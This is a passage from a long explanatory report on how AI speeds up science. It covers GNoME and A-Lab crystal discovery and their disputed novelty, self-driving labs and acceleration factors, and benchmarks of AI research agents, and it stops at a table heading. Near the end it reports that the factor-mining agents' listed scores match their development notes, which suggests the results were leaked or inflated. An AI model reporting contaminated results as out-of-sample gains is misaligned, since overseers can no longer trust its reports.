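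The time already saved may be larger. 2 Minute Medicine cites industry reports that AI has cut the time from discovery to the first human trial from six years to under 18 months in some cases. If rentosertib would otherwise have needed another four and a half years, AI shortened the whole path by about 30%. But that is a favourable case, and the saving comes from molecular design and other work as well as screening.

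Faster docking directly saves very little of the cost of developing a drug. ProMarket puts the cost of bringing one drug to market at roughly $2.6 billion, most of it for clinical trials and failed candidates. At an assumed five cents per core-hour, docking all 13.2 billion molecules would cost about $210,000, less than 0.01% of that. A faster docking program does not reduce the additional cost of making and testing the chosen molecules.

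Better molecules could save much more by failing less often. If Phase 1 success rises from 50% to 85% while Phase 2 success stays at 40%, each Phase 2 success requires about 3 Phase 1 trials instead of 5, and still requires 2.5 Phase 2 trials. Doubling the Phase 2 rate to 80% would halve the number of trials in both phases, but that requires better knowledge of which proteins to target, which a larger library of molecules does not provide.

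## Predicting new crystals and making them

Google DeepMind's system GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration) predicts inorganic crystals such as oxides, salts and alloys, which people use in batteries, lasers and computer chips. It checks its best predictions with a slower calculation and retrains on the results, so each round improves the predictions in the next. A docking program, by contrast, usually makes the same kinds of error in its second screen as in its first, because the laboratory results do not change it. GNoME greatly reduced the computation needed to predict crystals, but making them is still slow, and chemists dispute how many of the predictions are new materials.

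### What makes a crystal stable

A crystal is stable if no mixture of competing compounds, with the same atoms in the same proportions, has lower energy. Suppose that elements A and B have zero energy in pure form and that the compound AB has an energy of −400 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. The atoms of a proposed compound A₃B could instead form a mixture, half of them as pure A and half as AB, with an average energy of −200. If A₃B has an energy of −150, it lies 50 meV above the mixture and tends to break down into it. If it has an energy of −230, it is stable by 30 meV. In general, the decomposition energy is

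E_d = E − min Σ wᵢEᵢ

where E is the crystal's energy per atom, Eᵢ is that of competing compound i, wᵢ is the share of the atoms in that compound, and the minimum covers every possible mixture. A negative value means that the crystal is stable. On a plot of energy against composition, the lowest-energy mixtures form a boundary called the convex hull. Each newly found stable crystal lowers the hull and may push older compounds off it.

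Researchers estimate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation based on how densely electrons fill each region of space. A program shifts the atoms until the energy reaches a minimum. The standard calculation describes a crystal at absolute zero, without the effects of heat. Most academic laboratories can run it on only a handful of compounds at a time, according to a 2025 feature in Nature.

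### GNoME's six rounds

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) began with a neural network trained on about 69,000 crystals from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT results. The network treats each atom as a point, links atoms that lie close together, passes information along the links and predicts the crystal's total energy. Its average error was 21 meV per atom.

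In each round, a program first swapped elements in known crystals, sometimes replacing only some of an element's atoms. This produced more than a billion candidates over the whole project. Ten copies of the network then estimated each candidate's energy at 20 different volumes, because the crystal's volume had not yet adjusted to the swapped elements. Among candidates predicted to lie within 50 meV of the hull, the researchers used DFT to test the most promising structure for each chemical formula. They retrained the network on the results and added the stable crystals to the set of crystals used for the next round of swaps.

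A parallel search started from chemical formulas alone. For each formula the network rated as promising, a program generated 100 random arrangements of its atoms to test with DFT.

| | Start | After six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Network's average error (meV per atom) | 21 | 11 |
| Hit rate, full structures | below 6% | above 80% |
| Structures tested per hit | more than 16 | fewer than 1.25 |
| Hit rate, formulas only | below 3% | 33% |
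| Formulas tested per hit | more than 33 | about 3 |

A hit is a crystal more stable than any competing mixture in the Materials Project. This threshold did not rise as GNoME found better crystals. Of the 2.2 million structures that met it, only 381,000, about one in six, still qualified when the new structures were also compared with one another. That is still far more than the roughly 13,000 stable crystals other researchers added between 2021 and 2023.

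GNoME's hit rate rose more than tenfold, while ASI-Arch's success rate stayed roughly constant. This makes GNoME the clearest case so far of a research loop whose results improve its later proposals. Each DFT result helped train the filter, and each stable crystal became a parent of new candidates. Merchant and colleagues kept the network's design fixed while they added data, so a better design does not explain the gain. But they loosened the rules for generating candidates in later rounds, which accounts for some of the growth in the number of discoveries.

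### Diminishing returns in accuracy

The network's error fell as a power law, in proportion to N^(−b), where N is the amount of training data. The 2.2 million hits alone are about 32 times the original training set. If the final network trained on at least that many structures, the fall in error from 21 to 11 meV implies that b is at most about 0.19. Halving the error again would take at least 40 times as much data. This estimate is rough because the two errors come from different test sets.

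Accuracy therefore had steeply diminishing returns, yet the hit rate rose more than tenfold as the error halved. This is probably because stable crystals are rare among the candidates. Early on, most candidates that passed the filter did so because the network had underestimated their energy, much as scoring errors collect at the top of a docking list. DFT exposed these mistakes, and retraining corrected the network on the kinds of crystal it had misjudged.

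The hit rate for full structures now has little room to rise. Even a perfect filter would cut the tests per hit by only one-fifth, from 1.25 to 1. Finding many more crystals would take more DFT calculations or better candidates.

A more accurate form of DFT confirmed 84% of the predicted two- and three-element crystals, compared with 90% for the Materials Project. Experiments also support the predictions, since 736 of GNoME's structures match crystals that other scientists made independently. Those 736 are 0.2% of the 381,000, but this is not a success rate because nobody has tried to make most of the others.

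### How many of the crystals are new materials

Merchant and colleagues called their results "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds that were all three of novel, credible and useful. About 11% of the database entries contain one of six highly radioactive elements, such as actinium or plutonium, which makes them impractical for most uses, though users can easily filter them out.

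The more serious objection concerns the order of the atoms. GNoME's version of TbSmSeO₂ places terbium and samarium on separate sites in the crystal, but their ions have the same charge and nearly the same size. In a furnace they would almost certainly mix at random. Random mixing raises the entropy S, and at temperature T a crystal minimises E − TS, not E alone. For two elements in equal numbers, mixing lowers this quantity by

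kT ln 2

per mixed atom, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 kelvin (727 °C) this comes to about 60 meV. Two atoms in five can mix in TbSmSeO₂, so the benefit is about 24 meV per atom, over twice the network's average error. DFT at absolute zero leaves it out.

The omission also inflates the count of discoveries. Similar metals can often mix in any ratio, so a single material of variable composition can appear as many database entries. Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random and traced all ten to known structures, usually more symmetrical ones. This implies, with 95% confidence, that at least 74% of the database can be traced to known structures in the same way. Artificial ordering probably created many of the more than 45,500 new structure types that Merchant and colleagues counted.

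In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (2025), Jakob, Walsh and colleagues trained a model on crystals measured in experiments to recognise compounds that are likely to be disordered. Nature reports that the model classified 80% to 84% of GNoME's stable crystals as disordered. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) applied a cruder test to a subset of 45,195 GNoME structures. In 86% of them, at least two metals had atomic radii within 15% of each other, so they could swap places.

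*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports a much lower figure, finding a documented disordered parent for 0.73% of a sample of GNoME crystals. This is a lower bound, because experimental databases omit many disordered compounds. The measure is also narrower, because a crystal can be disordered without anyone having reported it before.

Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the paper's claims and had deliberately put different elements into known structures (*Google Says It Discovered Millions of New Materials With AI*). This is a fair reply on structure types, because a new composition in a known structure can have valuable properties, but it does not answer the objection about disorder. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of GNoME's lead researchers, accepts that many of the ordered structures will probably turn out to be disordered, and describes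 the system as a signpost to compounds worth investigating. The rise in hit rate is still good evidence that the loop learned to predict DFT results, but 381,000 is a poor estimate of how many distinct materials it found.

### A-Lab and its corrected results

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that makes predicted crystals. The researchers chose targets from the Materials Project that DFT placed on or very near the hull, and checked them against Google DeepMind's data. They kept only compounds that should survive in air and whose ingredients were easy to obtain.

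Models trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each target. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured the product by X-ray diffraction. A crystal's structure determines the angles and strengths of the X-ray beams it reflects. If no recipe gave a product that was more than half target material, a program used the reactions seen so far to propose new recipes.

The original paper reported 41 successes out of 58 targets in 17 days, and two more with human help. The corrected version reports 36 out of 57. A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about ten per successful target, and 30% of them worked. Recipes based on published work produced 30 of the 36 compounds, and learning from failed attempts added the other six.

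Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined the 36 compounds that the original paper classed as full successes, which are a different set from the 36 in the corrected total. They found problems with 35 of them, and some had more than one. In 24 cases, there was no evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and the product was more likely a known disordered compound. In 18, the calculated diffraction pattern fitted the measurement very poorly. Three compounds were already in the main database of experimentally known crystals.

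Five of the products were oxides of lead, antimony and one other metal. Chemists had reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays so similarly that diffraction could hardly have shown whether their atoms were arranged in an ordered pattern. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they do not present their own fits as definitive.

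Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab project, published more data in December 2023 to support the results, according to Chemistry World. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* quotes him as conceding that a human could analyse the diffraction patterns better. He told Nature that researchers normally count a disordered version of a predicted compound as a success.

In an *Author Correction* in January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues reported that they had re-analysed the patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of 40 successes, judged four inconclusive and removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, now has "inorganic" in place of "novel".

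The correction largely settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour. The remaining dispute is whether A-Lab made its target materials. If disordered versions count as successes, it made 63% of them, which is useful evidence about automated recipe-finding but not about the rate of discovery.

Judging by its failures, A-Lab would have gained more from better control of its reactions than from using more computing to predict stability more accurately. Slow reactions blocked 11 of the 17 compounds it failed to make, while errors in the DFT energies probably explain only three. Regrinding the powders by hand and heating them further produced two more targets. All the targets were close to the hull or below it, and among them Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear relation between a compound's decomposition energy and whether A-Lab made it.

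### Generating crystals to order

Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals with requested properties instead of filtering a huge list for stability. It starts with a random arrangement of atoms and refines it step by step. Tian Xie, who led the work, told *Nature* that this is much more efficient than creating millions of candidates by brute force. This approach could avoid many wasted tests, but a generator trained on ordered crystals can still propose an ordered version of a known disordered material. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* reports that a substantial share of generated structures that look new may be such versions.

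Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed a way to make existing generators follow geometric rules associated with unusual quantum properties. They generated millions of candidates and synthesised two, according to MIT's *New tool makes generative AI models more likely to create breakthrough materials*. Even a few candidates may matter in this field. MIT (2025) reports that a decade of research had identified only about a dozen candidates for quantum spin liquids, a class of materials that might be useful in quantum computers.

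### From predictions to useful materials

Other projects narrow their lists of candidates just as sharply. Helix (2026) describes a team that removed AI-predicted compounds with rare or toxic elements, chose six to make and reported one new crystal, a compound of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. GNoME's predictions have helped chemists make several new caesium compounds, which Google DeepMind says might be of interest for optical electronics and energy storage. These are laboratory results, still far from a product.

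At A-Lab's rate of 57 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 310 years to attempt all 381,000 of GNoME's stable crystals. Predicting another 381,000 would do little to increase the output of useful materials unless the new ones were better. Predictions of a specific property, or of whether a recipe will work, are now likely to be more useful than further predictions of stability.

In May 2025, MIT disavowed a widely cited paper about AI's effect on the whole process, stating that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data. The paper, released in November 2024 by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, reported that an AI tool had changed the productivity of about a thousand scientists at an unnamed company. Some articles present the study as sound, including Al Majalla's *AI models are dreaming up the materials of the future*.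 None of the paper's numbers can be used as evidence about returns to automated research, even when they are repeated in other publications.

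## Laboratories that choose and run their own experiments

A-Lab worked from a fixed list of crystals to make. Most robotic laboratories instead try to improve one measurable property, such as a film's conductivity or a reaction's yield, by changing the process settings. In a self-driving laboratory, robots make and measure each sample, and a program uses the results to choose the next one. Every test takes material and instrument time, so the program is designed to reach a good result in few tests.

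### Two cycles of a search

*Self-Driving Laboratories for Development of New Functional Materials and Optimizing Known Reactions* describes Ada, a laboratory that develops thin films for solar cells in an eight-step cycle. Robots mix an ink, spread it on a spinning plate, heat the film, photograph it, and measure its optical spectrum and conductance. Software then estimates how easily charge moves through the film, and Bayesian optimisation picks the next recipe.

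As in neural network tuning, a surrogate model predicts the result μ of each untested setting and the uncertainty σ of that prediction. A common rule picks the setting with the highest value of

λμ + (1 − λ)σ

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the program always tests the setting with the best prediction, and at λ = 0 it always tests the one it can predict least well.

Suppose a laboratory can heat a film to 100, 150, 200, 250 or 300 °C and wants the highest conductivity. It begins with two measurements, 40 units at 100 °C and 54 at 300 °C. The surrogate is a Gaussian process that starts from a prediction of 50 ± 10 everywhere and assumes that films heated to similar temperatures give similar results (with a length scale of 50 °C). With λ = 0.5, the program picks the temperature with the highest sum of prediction and uncertainty:

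| Temperature | Cycle 1: prediction + uncertainty | Cycle 2: prediction + uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 150 °C | 44 + 8 = 52 | 46 + 8 = 54 |
| 200 °C | 49 + 10 = 59 | 57 + 7 = 64 |
| 250 °C | 52 + 8 = 60 | measured: 62 |

In the first cycle the program picks 250 °C, and the robots make a film that measures 62. Refitting the surrogate raises the prediction for 200 °C from 49 to 57 but barely changes the prediction for 150 °C, which is further from 250 °C. In the second cycle the program picks 200 °C, where the prediction is below the 62 already measured but uncertain enough that the true value could be higher. A measurement of 66 would be a new best, while 53 would still be useful because it would mean the best temperature is probably close to 250 °C.

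Language models can also propose experiments, but they do not always learn from the results. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) cites a test by Gupta and colleagues, who shuffled the results before giving them to language-model agents. The agents often made the same choices anyway, which suggests that they relied on prior knowledge of the subject. Hur and Lee therefore propose passing both prior knowledge and results through a statistical surrogate.

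### Acceleration and enhancement factors

Researchers compare a guided search with a reference search, usually random choice, in two ways. If n(y) is the number of experiments a search needs to reach a result y, and M(n) is its best result after n experiments, then

acceleration factor: AF(y) = n_reference(y) / n_guided(y)

enhancement factor: EF(n) = M_guided(n) / M_reference(n)

Suppose a guided search reaches a yield of 80% after 10 experiments, while random choice reaches 64% after 10 experiments and 80% after 60. The acceleration factor at a yield of 80% is 60/10 = 6, and the enhancement factor after 10 experiments is 80/64 = 1.25. The same result can therefore be reported as a sixfold reduction in experiments or a 25% higher yield.

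The enhancement factor depends on the measurement scale. For a material meant to survive high temperatures, 80 °C against 64 °C gives a factor of 1.25, but the same temperatures in kelvin give 1.05. The acceleration factor is the same on both scales. The enhancement factor also has a ceiling, because random choice already gives a typical result on its first try. If the best possible yield is 90% and the median setting gives 45%, no method can have a typical enhancement factor above 2.

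### What the published comparisons found

*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that made 63 such comparisons. The median acceleration factor was 6, with a range of 1.3 to 100. About 60% of the papers it found on self-driving laboratories made no direct comparison.

The median acceleration factor combines comparisons with several baselines, including random choice, evenly spaced grids, human experts and other algorithms. Of the 33 factors the review lists, 19 compare a guided method with random search, and the median of those 19 is 5. Only seven of the 33 come from campaigns the review classes as experimental. Most of the rest come from replays, in which a program chooses from a table of finished measurements, with each result hidden until it is chosen.

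The choice of target can greatly change the acceleration factor. For one study of 3D-printed structures, the review lists a factor of 18 when the target is the best result from a grid search, and 56 when the target is the best result the guided search reached within a time budget.

Some factors also leave out the experiments that made the guided search possible. A laboratory called Smart Dope first ran 150 evenly spread experiments on light-emitting nanocrystals, and the best sample emitted 151 photons for every 100 it absorbed. Using a surrogate model trained on those results, it then reached 158 in four more experiments. The listed factor of 37.5 is 150 divided by 4. With the training experiments included, the guided search took 154 experiments to beat the best result from 150, which is not evidence of a large saving.

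Comparisons with people are rarer but more relevant, since few chemists choose experiments at random. In one study, 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimiser each tried to raise the yield of the same reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the optimiser's average overtook theirs by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments the optimiser found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

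Acceleration factors tended to rise with the number of adjustable settings, from 1.3 in a study with one setting to between 8 and 37.5 in those with nine or ten. This is probably because random choice gets worse quickly as settings are added. If a good result requires every setting to be within the right tenth of its range, random choice needs about 100 trials on average with two settings and 10,000 with four. A surrogate model can use a trend from one part of the range to rule out much of the rest. The pattern is loose, however, as factors ranged from 1.4 to 100 among studies with four settings.

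### Why the advantage peaks and then falls

Adesiji and colleagues found that the enhancement factor rises early in a campaign, peaks at about 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable setting, and then declines. For a process with four settings, the peak would come after 40 to 80 experiments.

The decline follows from diminishing returns to the guided search. Suppose the best possible score is 100. After 30 experiments, the guided search has reached 95 and random choice 70, so the enhancement factor is 1.36. After 300 experiments, the guided search has reached 100 and random choice 90, so the factor is 1.11. The guided search gained only 5 points from the last 270 experiments because little improvement was left, while random choice gained 20. The factor peaks when both best scores are growing at the same percentage rate.

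At that point the guided search is still at least as good as random choice, and its best result so far never falls. The acceleration factor can keep rising, because random choice needs a very large number of trials to match the last few points. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, it rose until the guided search found the optimum. When to stop therefore depends on how much the next experiment is likely to add and what it costs, not on either factor.

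The position of the peak also depends on the problem. In the same simulations, the number of experiments before the peak grew in proportion to the function's steepness, so a narrow spike in an otherwise flat range took longest to find. Measurement noise also delayed the peak, especially for the steepest functions.

### When guidance does worse than random choice

Rohr, Stein and colleagues (2020) found in *Benchmarking the acceleration of materials discovery by sequential learning* that the same guided methods can help or harm depending on the goal. They replayed searches on four sets of 2,121 metal-oxide catalysts for producing oxygen from water. Each set drew on six elements, with their proportions varied in steps of 10%. Earlier experiments had measured every catalyst, so the researchers knew which were in the top 1%.

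Finding any one of the 21 best catalysts was hard to speed up, because random choice has an even chance of finding one within about 69 tests and the surrogates needed 10 to 40 tests before their predictions were useful. In one set, the best method for this goal, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), was three times as fast as random choice.

There was much more room to improve on random choice when the goal was to find most of the best catalysts. Random choice would need about 1,700 tests to find 80% of them, while the two better surrogate models typically needed about 100. Across all goals and settings, the highest acceleration was about twentyfold. The advantage peaked at around 100 experiments, or 17 per element, and then shrank. This fits the range in the later review, but that review includes these data, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

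Some guided searches were slower than random choice. When the program tested only the catalysts it could predict least well, it found the best ones more slowly than random choice did. When it favoured catalysts with high predicted activity, it produced a worse model of the whole set than random choice did, however many experiments it ran, because it measured few poor catalysts. Some acceleration factors were well below 0.05, meaning the guided search needed more than 20 times as many experiments as random choice.

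Replays on five other datasets gave smaller but consistent gains. The datasets cover nanotube–polymer blends, silver nanoparticles, perovskites and two kinds of 3D-printed object, with three to five settings each. Here the enhancement factor compares the number of top candidates found. It peaked at 2 to 4 for four of the datasets and at about 8 for the fifth, which covers a barrel-shaped printed structure whose designers had tested 600 versions on a regular grid.

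Much of that difference comes from how researchers collected the data. Guided searches had already chosen many of the samples in the other four datasets, so a random pick from them was better than a random pick from all possible settings. The peak also fell for the barrel data when the benchmark used only a subset chosen by guided search. A low factor in a replay can therefore result from comparing the search with unusually good random picks.

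The choice of surrogate model also affected how many tests were needed. A Gaussian process that learned a separate length scale for each setting needed about 75 tests to find 80% of the toughest barrels, a random forest needed about 85, and a Gaussian process with one length scale for all settings needed about 170. Peak enhancement was at least 1 in all five datasets, whereas it fell below 1 in the worst catalyst cases. However, the five-dataset test covered only the search for top candidates, not building an accurate model.

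### Many settings and few experiments

Sahinidis (2026), in *Data-driven Optimization*, argues that Bayesian optimisation works worst under the conditions that matter most in real laboratories, including dozens of settings to adjust, tight budgets, noisy measurements, physical constraints and choices between distinct options such as solvents. He compared 42 optimisation programs on 502 problems with 1 to 300 variables. Within 2,500 evaluations, Bayesian optimisation solved about 9% of the problems, while branch-and-model, a new method he recommends, solved 81%. Like several other methods, branch-and-model divides the range of settings into regions and concentrates on the promising ones.

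These figures are consistent with the rise in acceleration factors, because with many settings a guided search can fall far short of the optimum and still beat random choice by a wide margin. The laboratory studies in the review's list of factors also vary at most ten settings, well below the dozens that concern Sahinidis.

The result is weaker evidence about small budgets. Most laboratory campaigns run far fewer than 2,500 evaluations, and the method that performs best after 2,500 may not be the best after 50. Many laboratories also need only a clear improvement, not a solution to the whole problem. Sahinidis has used a solver other than Bayesian optimisation to tune six settings of perovskite solar cells. Running that solver and Bayesian optimisation on the same cells with the same small budget would test his argument more directly.

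### The time that computing cannot save

Self-driving laboratories run far fewer trials than program searches. *Machine learning approaches for electrocatalyst design in water splitting* lists platforms that run about 50 to 200 experiments a day, including about 100 for a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool. At 100 a day, a laboratory would need about 55 years to test two million candidates, the number of programs in FunSearch's cost estimate. Printing metal parts is slower. Hur and Lee cite a system that takes about an hour per round.

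A daily total may also not show how often a laboratory can use its results to change its plan. A machine that processes a plate of 96 samples overnight and one that finishes a sample every 15 minutes both complete 96 a day, but the first can change its plan once a day and the second 96 times. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) therefore recommends that throughput reports also state how long a batch takes, how many devices run in parallel, and the resources spent on failed attempts and retries. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, warn that even the speed of optimisation cannot be compared directly between laboratories, because each experimental problem is different.

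The catalyst experiments give a concrete time budget. The researchers heated all 2,121 samples together for 10 hours and aged them together for 2 hours, then measured them one at a time. If F is the fixed time, t the time per measurement and n the number of measurements, the total is

T = F + n · t

Suppose each measurement takes two minutes, and guidance cuts the number needed from 2,000 to 100. The acceleration factor is 20, but the total time falls only from 78.7 hours to 15.3, a factor of about 5. Even a perfect program that needed a single measurement would take just over 12 hours, about 6.5 times faster than working without guidance. Rohr and colleagues note that, in their own results too, guidance reduces the time spent on measurements but not on batch preparation.

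Guidance can even slow the search if it prevents the laboratory from processing samples in a batch. If the laboratory heated and aged each sample separately and waited for its result before making the next, 100 cycles would take 50 days. Preparing all 2,121 samples together and measuring every one would take about three and a half days. A faster computer would hardly shorten the sequential search, because if the program took one minute to choose each sample, eliminating that minute would save 100 minutes out of 50 days.

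More computing can still help indirectly, by replacing some physical tests with simulations or cheaper measurements. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) notes that a validated simulation can rule out many candidates before physical testing, but researchers need real measurements to know where to trust it. Hur and Lee propose estimating a metal's tensile strength from a quick hardness test, and running the full test only when the estimate is too uncertain. This fails if hidden pores weaken the metal, because a hardness test cannot detect them. Hur and Lee are still building the laboratory that would show how much time their method saves.

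### More ideas than laboratories can test

A survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain suggests that AI has sped up the work before the experiment more than the experiment itself (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, *AI in Science: Early Insights*, 2026). Those who reported a net time saving from AI saved just under seven hours a week on average, and they spent most of that time on further research. Of all the scientists surveyed, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

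*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of respondents named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

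Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters. A mathematician can check a proof on a computer, but a biologist may have to make a protein to check a prediction about it. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automation is still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder when a study involves animals.

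The survey measures what scientists believe about their own work, not how many discoveries they make. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI, and they recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The survey also did not assess the quality of the untested hypotheses. More laboratory capacity could quickly produce results if these hypotheses are good, but little is lost by leaving them untested if they are poor.

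Codreanu told Gamble that AI might help scientists choose which hypotheses to test first. If the quality of hypotheses follows a normal distribution, the best one on a list improves only slowly as the list grows, so a longer list has limited benefit even with a perfect ranking. Ranking errors would reduce the benefit further, and finding them takes experiments.

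## AI agents that carry out machine-learning research

Machine-learning experiments run entirely on computers, so an AI agent can carry out every step without waiting for a robot or a furnace. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a code editor and a terminal. Unlike a hyperparameter tuner, which only fills in values for settings that a person has listed, an agent starts from a goal, such as lowering a model's error, and forms its own hypotheses about what might help. It writes the code to test them, chooses which experiments to run, interprets the results and decides when to stop, and it can waste computing power at any of these steps.

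Researchers can give such an agent more compute in three main ways. They can run it for longer, so that it can build on its own results. They can run several agents in parallel, each starting from scratch, and keep the best result. Or they can use a stronger model, which usually uses more compute per step but proposes better experiments.

### Agents and people on the same clock

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published RE-Bench in 2024, a set of seven research tasks such as speeding up a GPU kernel or using small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one. 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best AI agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high.

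The agents wrote and tested code more than ten times as fast as people, which explains much of their early lead. The experts gained more from additional time. These results are now outdated, because the agents used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which are two years old.

The tests of 2026 use much more computing time. An eight-hour attempt at RE-Bench used at most 64 GPU-hours, while InnovationEval, a test by the research institute Epoch AI, gave each model 3,000 (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). OpenRSI, an early-stage benchmark project, lists sample tasks that take 5,815 to 20,864 GPU-hours per run on Nvidia H100s. InnovationEval and OpenRSI both compare agents with a finished human result instead of with people working to the same deadline, so they can show whether an agent matches that result, but not the budget at which people would overtake the agent.

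Newer models also do better on company tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal suite of research tasks, which include debugging research systems and improving training recipes. Without a curve of score against budget, this gain can't be converted into an equivalent amount of compute.

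### More time, more attempts or a newer model

OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) varied all three kinds of spending. The benchmark consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, and an agent's score is the number of competitions in which its entry would have won a medal.

| Model | Hours per attempt | Attempts | Competitions with a medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 | 1 | 8.7% |
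| GPT-4o | 100 | 1 | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 6 | 17.0% |
| o1-preview | 24 | 1 | 16.9% |
| o1-preview | 24 | 8 | 34.1% |

Running GPT-4o about four times as long added 3 points. Giving it six attempts added 8 points, about as much as switching to o1-preview.

If o1-preview had the same 16.9% chance of a medal in every competition, eight independent attempts would have won at least one medal in 77% of competitions. The actual figure was 34.1%, so the model must have won medals repeatedly in some competitions and almost never in others. Extra attempts make up for bad luck, but they add little on tasks that are beyond the model. The figures for several attempts also count a success if any entry would have won a medal, even if the agent could not have told which one to submit.

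Longer runs may be worth more with newer systems, such as the linked agents in *AIRA_2*, which kept improving up to 72 hours.

In Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent makes a series of small edits to training code and keeps an edit only if the error falls. In March 2026, Karpathy left the agent running on a small model for about two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, or one in 35. Together, the kept changes cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That is a reduction of 11%, or about 0.6% per kept change. If the 700 trials had been independent random draws, about seven would have beaten every earlier trial. The agent could find more improvements because each trial started from the best version so far.

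The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to just under 3 minutes in January 2025, then by only about another fifth over the next nine months. People did most of this work, and nobody recorded the total effort or compute used, so the record times show progress by date but not the return to effort or compute.

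*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), by researchers at Meta, turned the contest into a test for agents. Agents received the code for one record and had to reproduce the next record's speed-up. Even with detailed hints, they recovered less than half of that speed-up on average.

### Search depth in financial research

*From Search to Research* measured how results change with the length of a run. In each of its 50 tasks, an agent had to build a factor, a formula that ranks stocks by their expected returns. Nine models worked on Chinese stocks for ten rounds per task. In each round the agent wrote or revised a factor, ran a backtest (a simulation of trading on past prices) and recorded what it had learned. The main measure of quality was the Sharpe ratio after trading costs (a strategy's average return divided by the variability of its returns).

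For the eight models with a known score on a general capability index, this curve fits the average Sharpe ratio:

Q = 26.383 + 0.430C − 25.588 · b^(−0.020)

where b is the number of rounds and C is the model's capability, in standard deviations from the group's average. The exponent is so small that the curve is almost logarithmic, and each doubling of the rounds adds about 0.34. Going from three rounds to six adds about 0.11 per round, and going from six to ten adds 0.06. A model one standard deviation more capable gains 0.43, about as much as running 2.4 times as many rounds.

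For each of three models, five separate two-round searches scored 5 to 6 points higher than one ten-round search, on a scale where 100 is the best model's average Sharpe ratio. The start of a search mattered more than the later rounds. When the stronger GLM-5.3 did the first three rounds and Qwen3.7-Plus the other seven, the score was 76.4, compared with 72.3 with the models swapped. A laboratory could therefore save money by using an expensive model to start a project and a cheaper one to refine it.

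These gains are useful only if they carry over to data the agent has not seen. A search that tries many formulas on the same prices will find some that fit by chance. The agents therefore saw backtests only for January 2013 to June 2024, and the official scores come from the following two years.

The published details leave some doubt about how well this separation worked. The model MiniMax-M3 wrote in its notes that adding an unrelated signal raised a factor's Sharpe ratio from 0.184 to 0.855. The paper's task-by-task results list the same 0.855 for that factor, and other figures also match the agents' notes to three decimals. The notes should contain only development results, so at least some of the listed gains appear to come from data the agents had already searched.

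Two years of later data are also a noisy test. The standard error of one factor's annual Sharpe ratio is about 1/√2, or 0.7, which is twice the gain from doubling the rounds. Averaging over 50 tasks reduces this error, but by less than it would if the factors were independent, because they all trade in the same market.

### Choosing which experiments to buy

Rounds of factor mining use roughly similar amounts of resources, but training experiments can differ by a factor of thousands. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents choose among such experiments. Each of its 30 tasks is to find a scaling law, a formula that predicts the performance of large models from smaller training runs. The agent receives a catalogue of past experiments that lists the charge for seeing each result, usually the number of computing operations the experiment required. It requests results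 in batches, revises its formula and stops when it chooses. The benchmark then tests the formula on larger experiments whose results the agent could not request.

The measure of accuracy is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the formula) / (squared error of predicting the average)

A perfect formula scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average of the hidden results scores 0. In a second version of each task, the agent received all the catalogue's results free. These are the median scores:

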